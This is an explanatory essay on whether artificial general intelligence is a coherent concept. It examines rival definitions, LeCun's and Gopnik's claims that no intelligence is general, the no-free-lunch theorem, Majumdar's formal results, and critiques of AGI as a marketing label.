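# Is AGI a coherent concept, and does calling it fake ignore the trend in AI capabilities?

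## What AGI means and what people mean when they call it fake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, as opposed to one that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their stated goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

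Within days, some researchers objected to the claim and others to the term "AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, saw "no sufficiently stable definition" against which to check Brockman's claim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) had already quoted a harsher verdict from a 2024 work by Mueller, which dismisses AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes".

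These objections are easy to run together under the word "fake", and they need quite different evidence.

### From a 1997 paper to a company goal

The founders of AI research in the 1950s hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence in a machine, and called the project simply artificial intelligence. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term "artificial general intelligence" to the mid-20th century, but that date fits the ambition better than the phrase. The earliest known use of the phrase is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which did not start a movement. Gubrud had in mind machines that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind.

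The term came back into use in the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was preparing a book on machines that could think broadly and wanted a title that set it apart from narrow AI, the single-task programs most of the field was building. Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and his allies had come through the AI winter of the 1990s, a slump in funding and confidence. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked then of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

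Companies then adopted the term. Legg and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence, OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek has the same goal. AGI once meant a machine that could do any task a person can, including making coffee and fixing cars. But robotics lagged behind software, and according to Science News, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person does at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones among those. The term also appeared in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When a reporter asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in that contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the New Stack report of this exchange.

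### Three definitions that pick out different machines

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", a goal that Franzen (2026) recalled in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* on the day of Astra's release. This definition does not require the machine to think as people do or to be conscious.

Under a second definition, AGI is an AI that matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) calls this wording widely cited. Researchers have tried to turn the definition into a score. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten concrete tests based on a similar idea. The tests include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new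 video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, so the list tests for what the best people can do as well as what an ordinary educated person can.

François Chollet, a computer scientist formerly at Google, looks instead at how well a system learns. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". To measure it, he released a benchmark called ARC-AGI, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task shows a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, and the system must work out the pattern and produce a new grid that fits it. The tasks are meant to test whether a model can pick up skills that its training did not contain. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, holds a similar standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact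 than us" and would learn better from less data, without having to train on the whole internet first.

The same machine can count as AGI under one of the three definitions but not another. A model trained exhaustively on every paid occupation, but unable to learn anything further, would satisfy the charter and fail Chollet's standard. A program that could master any new skill from a handful of examples, but had so far learned very little, would meet Chollet's standard but not the charter's. A machine that equaled an educated adult in every respect could also fail the charter by outperforming hardly anyone at work, since an educated adult cannot step into the job of a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Huang offered another standard in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg notes that Huang did not mention this test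 when he declared AGI in September.

Part of the trouble is that each definition of AGI combines breadth and level. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and level is how well it does them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, which were general but rather bad. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans across most cognitive work, has both great breadth and a high level of ability. Goertzel and other pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, because "the human level is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. The press and the companies call Astra a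 "frontier model", which is a more modest term. It means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a model can be that without being AGI on any definition.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls AGI fake may mean that no present system is AGI (a claim about status), that no system ever could be AGI (possibility), that the term has no definite meaning (coherence), or that the term misleads people or does harm (usefulness).

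The status claim can be tested once AGI has been defined. Failures within the scope of the definition support the claim, and a system that meets the definition under stated conditions refutes it. Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures would count heavily against a claim to have matched the whole human range, but for little against a claim to meet the charter's definition, which requires only most economically valuable work. The economist Basil Halperin, who also denies that AGI is here, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model did the job, but Halperin had to watch over it for three hours. This is one anecdote about a superseded model, but it is relevant to the charter's requirement of high autonomy.

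Successes should be interpreted with the same care. Astra did very well on the latest version of ARC-AGI, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) likewise called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Walsh's reason for caution was that the benchmark covers one part of human intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. A claim about whether AGI has been reached also needs a date, since the next release may overturn it. Even in hindsight, it may be hard to say when AGI arrived. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman had expected AGI to come in one big moment and now says that it came in bits and pieces.

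Showing that AGI is impossible requires a law of nature or a proof that rules out every such machine. A list of today's models' mistakes, however long, is not enough. The usual candidate for a proof is the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning across all possible problems. One working system would refute the impossibility claim. Even without one, the claim is hard to defend if AGI means a machine with the human range of abilities, because the human brain is a physical system that already has that range. Anyone who says no machine could match it has to name something that brains do and machines cannot. This argument does not apply if AGI means success at every conceivable problem, since people do not meet that standard either.

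Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that specialists still dispute whether the term means anything at all. Here, a concept counts as coherent if it contradicts neither itself nor a known theorem and sorts at least the clear cases. To show that AGI fails this test, a critic could derive a contradiction from its definition, or show that informed people with the same facts disagree even about easy examples. All three definitions above exclude a pocket calculator and include a machine that learned and did all human work better than the people who now do it. Astra lies between these cases, but a dispute over a borderline case does not show that a concept is empty, any more than disputes over who is bald show that "bald" is meaningless.

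The critics do have evidence of confusion. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. She thinks "economically valuable" is no clearer, because the value of work depends on wages, regulation and institutions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the capacity to learn any task, and success on data absent from training. This shows that the word is ambiguous rather than meaningless, and a speaker can fix the ambiguity by choosing one definition. The finding is therefore a strong objection to people who announce AGI without defining it, but a much weaker one to those who do define it.

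The coherence claim is also hard to reconcile with the status claim. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, then "Astra is not AGI" has no more content than "Astra is AGI". Johnson's reason for not believing that Astra has achieved AGI is that the term has no stable definition. Strictly, that is a reason to think nobody could show whether Astra has achieved AGI.

Judging whether the term "AGI" is useful means comparing what researchers, investors and governments do when they aim at AGI with what they do when they name particular abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, leads to experiments based on vague concepts, and hides choices about values behind technical language. They want researchers to set specific goals instead. However, the term helped Goertzel's community by giving a neglected research aim a shared name in a hostile period.

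A disputed meaning does not by itself make a concept harmful, as the same paper grants. It cites privacy and fairness, which experts dispute but law and engineering still need. A precise meaning does not prevent harm either. Benchmark scores are precise, and the paper blames chasing top scores for a good deal of poor science.

People in the dispute combine these positions. Altman calls the term irrelevant and also says that AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Brockman concedes that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" but welcomes everyone to the AGI era. Marcus denies that AGI has arrived, but he helped write a list of tests for it, which suggests he thinks the term has meaning.

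### Two machines that nobody had built in 1900

In 1900, nobody could point to an aeroplane that carried a pilot under its own power, or to a perpetual motion machine, which would run forever and do useful work without any supply of energy. Inventors had failed at both for centuries, so you could not distinguish the two by counting working examples alone.

In 1900, neither a piloted, powered aeroplane nor a perpetual motion machine existed, and that fact alone did not indicate that the aeroplane was only three years away. Other evidence distinguished the two. Birds are heavier than air and fly. Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides before his death in 1896, and in the same year Samuel Langley's steam-powered model flew about a kilometre with no one aboard. The remaining problems were controlling the aircraft and building an engine light enough for its power, and the Wright brothers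 flew in 1903. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists had established in the middle of the 19th century, so no improvement in workmanship could make it possible.

Perpetual motion also shows that a concept can be impossible without being meaningless. Everyone understands what the machine is supposed to do, and physicists can rule it out because the description is clear. A concept that contradicts a mathematical theorem, however, is incoherent as well as impossible. One example is squaring the circle, which means constructing with ruler and compass a square of exactly the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that no such construction exists. If the no-free-lunch theorem really excluded general intelligence, AGI would be incoherent in the same way.

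Human brains show that AGI, in the sense of a system with the human range of abilities, is possible, just as birds showed that flight was possible. They don't show that engineers know how to build it or how long they will need. In 1900, an army that wanted to know how soon aircraft would matter would have learned much more from the falling weight of engines per horsepower than from a definition of "flying machine".

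## The view that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the Turing Award, does not accept the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. The brain exists and works, but in LeCun's view it is not general. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He had told a Paris audience earlier that year that his team at Meta avoided the term AGI as "kind of a misnomer", in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

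In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors developed the remark into a full argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that human intelligence is specialised, that the popular definitions of AGI all fail basic tests, and that researchers should aim for something else. If it is right, "artificial general intelligence" is a contradiction in terms whenever it means a machine with our range of abilities.

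### People as specialists

People commonly give two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, use tools and think abstractly, and these abilities serve many purposes. The second is that humanity as a whole looks general, because people can train to be doctors, mathematicians, plumbers or chess players. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

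Their own account starts from evolution. Natural selection made our ancestors good at what survival in the physical world required, and we mistake this for being good at everything. This fits Moravec's paradox, the 1980s observation that walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess and calculus. LeCun says "we suck" at chess because a person cannot hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

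Chess shows a limit on how well people can do something more than on the range of things they can do. Carlsen can learn the game, play it and teach it, even if a machine plays it better. Echolocation, another of the paper's examples, is a better example of a gap in range, although some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues. Some tasks are surely beyond any person, such as memorising a billion random digits. But this would show that people are not general only if "general" means able to do everything.

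### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A feasible definition describes something that could exist in theory. If a definition claims generality, it is consistent only if what it describes really is general. An assessable definition comes with a measure of progress and suggests intermediate goals.

They also sort definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all tasks, all important tasks, or only those humans can do. The definitions they criticize include those by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, by a group of researchers at the same company, and by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

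| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Failure | Reason the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not consistent; not assessable | It covers only paid work; testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |
| Does nearly every cognitive task that humans can (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It is limited to humans and leaves out physical tasks |
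| Acquires new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level (Google DeepMind researchers) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot provide so much direct performance |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | The range includes every environment a computer could simulate |

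The authors list OpenAI's definition of AGI twice in their table, with a different failure each time, and note that a definition can fail for more than one reason.

Four of these six definitions fail the consistency test, but only if "general" means "without exception", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses, though not all. The definitions also don't depend on the word. "A machine as versatile as a well-educated adult" describes the same machine whether or not anyone calls it general.

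The paper anticipates this reply and answers that semantics matter when a whole field chooses its goal. It argues that a mistaken idea of generality hides how engineers could build such a system and encourages them to imitate people, which is too narrow an aim. These are reasons to choose a better goal or name, and they support the claim that the term AGI misleads people, but they do not reveal a contradiction in what the definitions describe.

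The feasibility test is a more serious threat, because here the authors appeal to a theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert published a proof, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, that all learning algorithms have the same average error rate as random guessing when the average covers every possible rule that could connect inputs to outputs. The average gives each rule the same weight and counts only errors in predicting outputs the algorithm has not yet seen. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem.

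A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a rule labels each of three inputs, A, B and C, "yes" or "no". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. If a learner is told that A and B are both "yes", two rules still fit, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. Predicting "yes" for C is right under the first rule and wrong under the second, so it scores 50% on average, and so does predicting "no". More data would not help. With a hundred inputs, ninety-nine of them already labelled "yes", two rules would still fit and every learner would still average 50% on the last input.

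The tie depends on giving both remaining rules the same weight. Suppose instead that each extra bit in a rule's shortest description halves its weight, so that simpler rules get more. If "always yes" takes two bits to describe and "yes, except for C" takes four, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, which makes the first rule four times as likely as the second. A learner that guesses "yes" for C now scores 80%, and one that guesses "no" scores 20%. These lengths are invented, and real ones would depend on the language used to describe the rules. The choice of language matters less for large problems, because switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount.

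The theorem therefore limits real learners only if the world resembles an equal mixture of all possible rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that the world does not. Almost all possible sequences of data are patternless, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Yet ordinary software easily compresses text and photographs, so these belong to the tiny minority that have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that real problems share much of their structure, that neural networks are well suited to that structure, and that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from simple data.

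The theorem also gives no advantage to specialized systems. If every rule that could connect a protein's chemical sequence to its shape is weighted equally, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does no better on unseen proteins than random guessing. AlphaFold works because real proteins obey physics and share ancestors, so some rules are far more likely than others. Every learner, broad or narrow, needs assumptions about which rules are more likely. Whether one set of assumptions can serve a broad range of tasks is an empirical question that the theorem does not answer.

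Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so a system that concentrated on a few tasks would beat it. The argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. But a child who learns long multiplication can then multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers without learning each pair separately.

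The argument is stronger where tasks compete. Training a model on one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer, and AlphaFold's designers did very well by concentrating on predicting protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that also folds laundry to predict protein structures less well than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally. Some large language models already send each piece of input to a few specialised components, so a system made of specialised parts can still be general for its users. The advantages of specialisation also don't rule out a machine that matches an educated adult at every task, even if a specialist could beat it at each one.

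### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter built the preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence that covers every environment a computer could simulate. In 2007 they defined the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any method of choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
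- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
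- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
- Σ (capital sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, mainly because nobody can compute K for every environment. To know that a program is the shortest, you must rule out every shorter one. Some of these may run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score by testing agents on a random sample of short programs. Any such estimate still depends on the programming language, because a strange language can make strange environments count as simple.

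Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in so many environments. However, the weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carry 99% of the total weight, and an agent doesn't need to spread its effort evenly over infinitely many tasks to score high. They are probably right that no real machine could get the maximum score, since even a very short program can pose an extremely hard problem. But the formula gives every agent a score, and an agent can improve its score without reaching the maximum.

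### "General" and "universal"

In a social media reply to LeCun's podcast remarks, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he calls a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this, and likens them to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

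Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused the two ideas. They argue that humans are general in neither sense. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, and think it would not matter if it were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. They say we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because we cannot see our blind spots.

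The arithmetic supports this view. A rule that gives a yes or no answer based on three hundred yes/no facts has to cover 2^300 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A typical rule of this kind has no pattern, so the only way to store it is to list every answer, which no brain or other physical object could do. But if "general" required mastery of all such rules, the word would apply to nothing that could exist, so it would not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

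Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, even the cheapest laptop can carry out any computation. It could even "learn" any computable rule by trying every possible program in order of length, though for most problems this would take billions of years. Human intelligence is remarkable because people learn many kinds of things in a reasonable time and from a moderate amount of experience. A useful definition of generality has to include those limits on time and data.

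Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already taken a position between the two. He wrote that general intelligence is not something a system either has or lacks, and that AGI in an absolute, universal sense is an unsound goal. But he thought engineers might gradually build systems that cover the same scope as human intelligence, and perhaps go further. Goldfeder and colleagues call their proposal very similar to Chollet's, except that he uses the word "general" and thinks researchers should measure progress against humans.

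### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills.

The authors expect progress towards SAI to come from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from others. They also favour world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan. LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, he argued that large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has long pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, far less than self-driving systems have needed. On the December podcast he complained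 that robots still cannot do what any cat can.

One of LeCun's technical arguments is that errors accumulate because language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, an answer of n steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of a thousand steps would be correct about four times in 100,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the whole answer wrong, so it does not apply to a model that corrects its mistakes.

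These points are about which method will work and what machines cannot yet do, so they don't show that AGI is an incoherent idea. LeCun's critics would accept the comparison behind the examples of the teenager and the cat, which is that living things learn many skills quickly and machines should be able to do the same.

SAI does not clearly do better than AGI on the authors' three tests. It seems feasible because no theorem rules it out and people between them already learn every human task, but the same evidence makes a machine with the human range seem feasible too. The authors think SAI avoids the resource problem because it has to be able to learn tasks, not do them all at once. That distinction is fair, but it helps any definition of AGI based on learning just as much.

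SAI passes the consistency test easily because it is not presented as general. But it fits awkwardly with the paper's slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, since an SAI could learn to do either. The slogan may refer to separate specialists produced by one learning system, but most people would call that system general.

The paper's own definition has the most trouble with the assessability test. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and bookkeeping in a month, and another does the reverse. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each task counts. The paper counts tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", but it doesn't define utility. It objects to OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but they would also need one to test whether a system can learn "any task humans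 can do". Testers could sample tasks instead, but they could do that for AGI as well.

SAI is also a more ambitious goal than most versions of AGI, because a machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do would, once trained, far exceed an educated adult. A LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He considers forecasts of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", but that is a disagreement about timing and method. Citing his view that general intelligence does not exist as evidence that AI will remain below human level misunderstands him.

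### Gopnik's several intelligences

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also rejects the idea of general intelligence, based on the study of children. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor long-term planners.

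Gopnik links these trade-offs to three stages of life, according to the summary of her 2025 lecture *Transmission Versus Truth* at the Santa Fe Institute. Children explore and look for the truth, adults pursue goals and resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. She sees a similar division in AI. Systems that learn by trial and error, driven by something like curiosity, can explore, while large language models transmit what people have already written. Her Berkeley lecture *Three Ages and Three Intelligences* contrasts this view with the idea of a single measure of intelligence "often called AGI".

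If Gopnik is right, nobody can rank all minds on one scale, which is a problem for people who describe AGI as a point on a line from insects through humans to superintelligence. But a definition based on breadth does not need a single scale. The events of a decathlon also conflict, since the muscle that helps in the shot put slows a runner in the 1,500 metres. A decathlete is worse than the specialists at most events but still has a broad athletic ability that they lack. Gopnik herself thinks that the full sequence of life stages makes humans highly adaptable to changing environments. A brain goes through these stages one after another, whereas engineers could run an exploring system and a planning system side by side.

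Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a single underlying factor, called g. Others, including the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan, dispute that explanation. The dispute is about why some people score higher than others, so even if g does not exist, humans can still learn the same range of tasks.

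One can reject a single scale of intelligence and still keep the concept of general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that an AI's abilities need not follow the human pattern. A system might make errors that look absurd to us and still have outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the broad abilities we would expect of a person with that score.

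### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026) tries to settle mathematically whether AGI is a coherent concept in *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026. The paper defines AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. To count as AGI, the agent must satisfy nine axioms. Five require it to succeed at most tasks, adapt quickly to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine skills, and cope with small changes. The other four concern autonomy, tool use, accurate confidence in its own success, and obedience to constraints.

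Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof picks one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent can count as AGI if only the first task comes up, but not if only the second does. The theorem is correct, and the same would be true of almost any measure of competence, including a school exam.

Some of the later theorems prove less than Majumdar says they do. One is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's AGI status. The proof shifts probability onto a task the agent fails, but it works only if the shift is larger than the failure rate the axiom allows. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%. A shift of three percentage points can raise its failures to 4% at most, so the agent still satisfies the axiom.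 The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, because it holds only if the robustness axiom allows no failures.

Another theorem concerns transfer, the use of earlier experience on new tasks. It compares an agent's average score on its practice tasks with its true average over the whole distribution. The expected gap between them is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the amount of information about those tasks that the agent has absorbed. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem limits how misleading the practice scores can be, and they become less misleading as the number of tasks grows, which helps anyone who wants to test for AGI in Majumdar's sense. Majumdar incorrectly presents it as a limit on how far learning can generalise.

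Majumdar's most striking result is that no program could inspect every possible agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent is AGI. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about how programs behave. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. A tester could run such an agent on a task and look at the result, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies. Even if it does, it applies equally to whether a program sorts lists correctly, which is a clear question that programmers routinely answer for particular programs.

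Majumdar also concludes that an AI could not improve itself by a process that relied on certifying each new version as AGI, but accepts that agents may improve by testing each new version on a sample of tasks and keeping it if it does better.

The theorems leave room for a meaningful definition of AGI, and Majumdar's own is an example. Majumdar concludes that strong claims about AGI are "undefined" until the speaker specifies the tasks, the scoring and the resources. A car's speed is likewise undefined until someone says what it is relative to, and drivers get by because everyone assumes the road. "Human-level" is meant to supply such a reference point for AGI. Majumdar objects, much as Rebecca Johnson does, that humans vary too much and that nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine the scores. A definition that settles these points avoids the objection.

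Majumdar calls predictions that AGI will arrive by a certain date "category errors". That criticism is fair when a prediction gives a date without saying what would count as AGI. But a prediction can be definite enough to turn out wrong. For example, someone could predict that by 2030 a single system will do nine in ten of the tasks on a published list of office work, at a stated cost and as well as the people who do them now.

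## The view that AGI is a label that serves its users

Public talk of AGI rarely comes with a list of tasks, a cost and a deadline. Some critics think this vagueness is the most important fact about the term, because it lets companies promise almost anything with little accountability. Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, ask what people gain by using the word. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that the term helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, goes further and calls the smarter-than-human machine a dream rather than a technology.

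### A promise that outranks other aims

Hanna and Bender think belief in AGI leads people to entrust work such as running social services or doing science to a program that is good only at predicting words. They think it also leads people to accept losses now in return for abundance later. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" and make consumer goods almost free. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, modeled on a basic income. People who lost their wages would then depend on a promised share in machines that somebody else owns. Hanna and Bender call all this a cover for abandoning the social contract.

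The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Companies that sold earlier technical fixes had to show how their product would solve the problem. Someone who promises AGI can skip that step, because the AGI is supposed to find the solution. When Schmidt applies this reasoning to climate change, he leaves out international cooperation, political will and the cost of rehousing people.

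AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI shifts authority from people who know a subject to people who know AI. As an example, it cites a team's report in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors that the team had missed. Nurses and parents have also had to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI, and AI Now expects that fight to get harder if everyone assumes that AI will soon make the best decisions.

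As long as AGI seems close, investors keep paying for data centres, and the few companies that already control the computing power and data benefit most. AI Now sees a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme aimed at general advances in AI but did not meet its own goals.

Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The link to Stargate is easy to document, since Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a backer, said at the project's launch press conference that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The link to the ban needs more evidence, because companies also lobbied for it to avoid fifty different sets of rules. The Senate then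 voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so any influence the promise of AGI had on Congress was limited.

### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply a similar critique to science. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call one trap the "illusion of consensus", the mistaken belief that people who use the same word share a goal. Another is "supercharging bad science". If researchers have not defined the ability they are studying, no result can count against their claim, and they use everyday words in place of a definition. One team, for example, took a model's skill at linking objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers also present exploratory work, in which they look for patterns, as if it had tested a hypothesis set beforehand.

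"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score as an example. The score does involve such a choice, because it weights environments only by their simplicity. An environment that matters a great deal to people counts no more than an equally simple one that matters to nobody.

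In a "goal lottery", a goal wins through luck or incentives rather than merit. For example, deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel processing happened to be available. The paper uses incentives to explain why OpenAI's charter measures success by economic value. "Generality debt" builds up when developers call a tool general, which lets them put off deciding what it is for, much as technical debt builds up when programmers postpone repairs. The tool is then hard to test under normal operating conditions, because nobody has said what those are.

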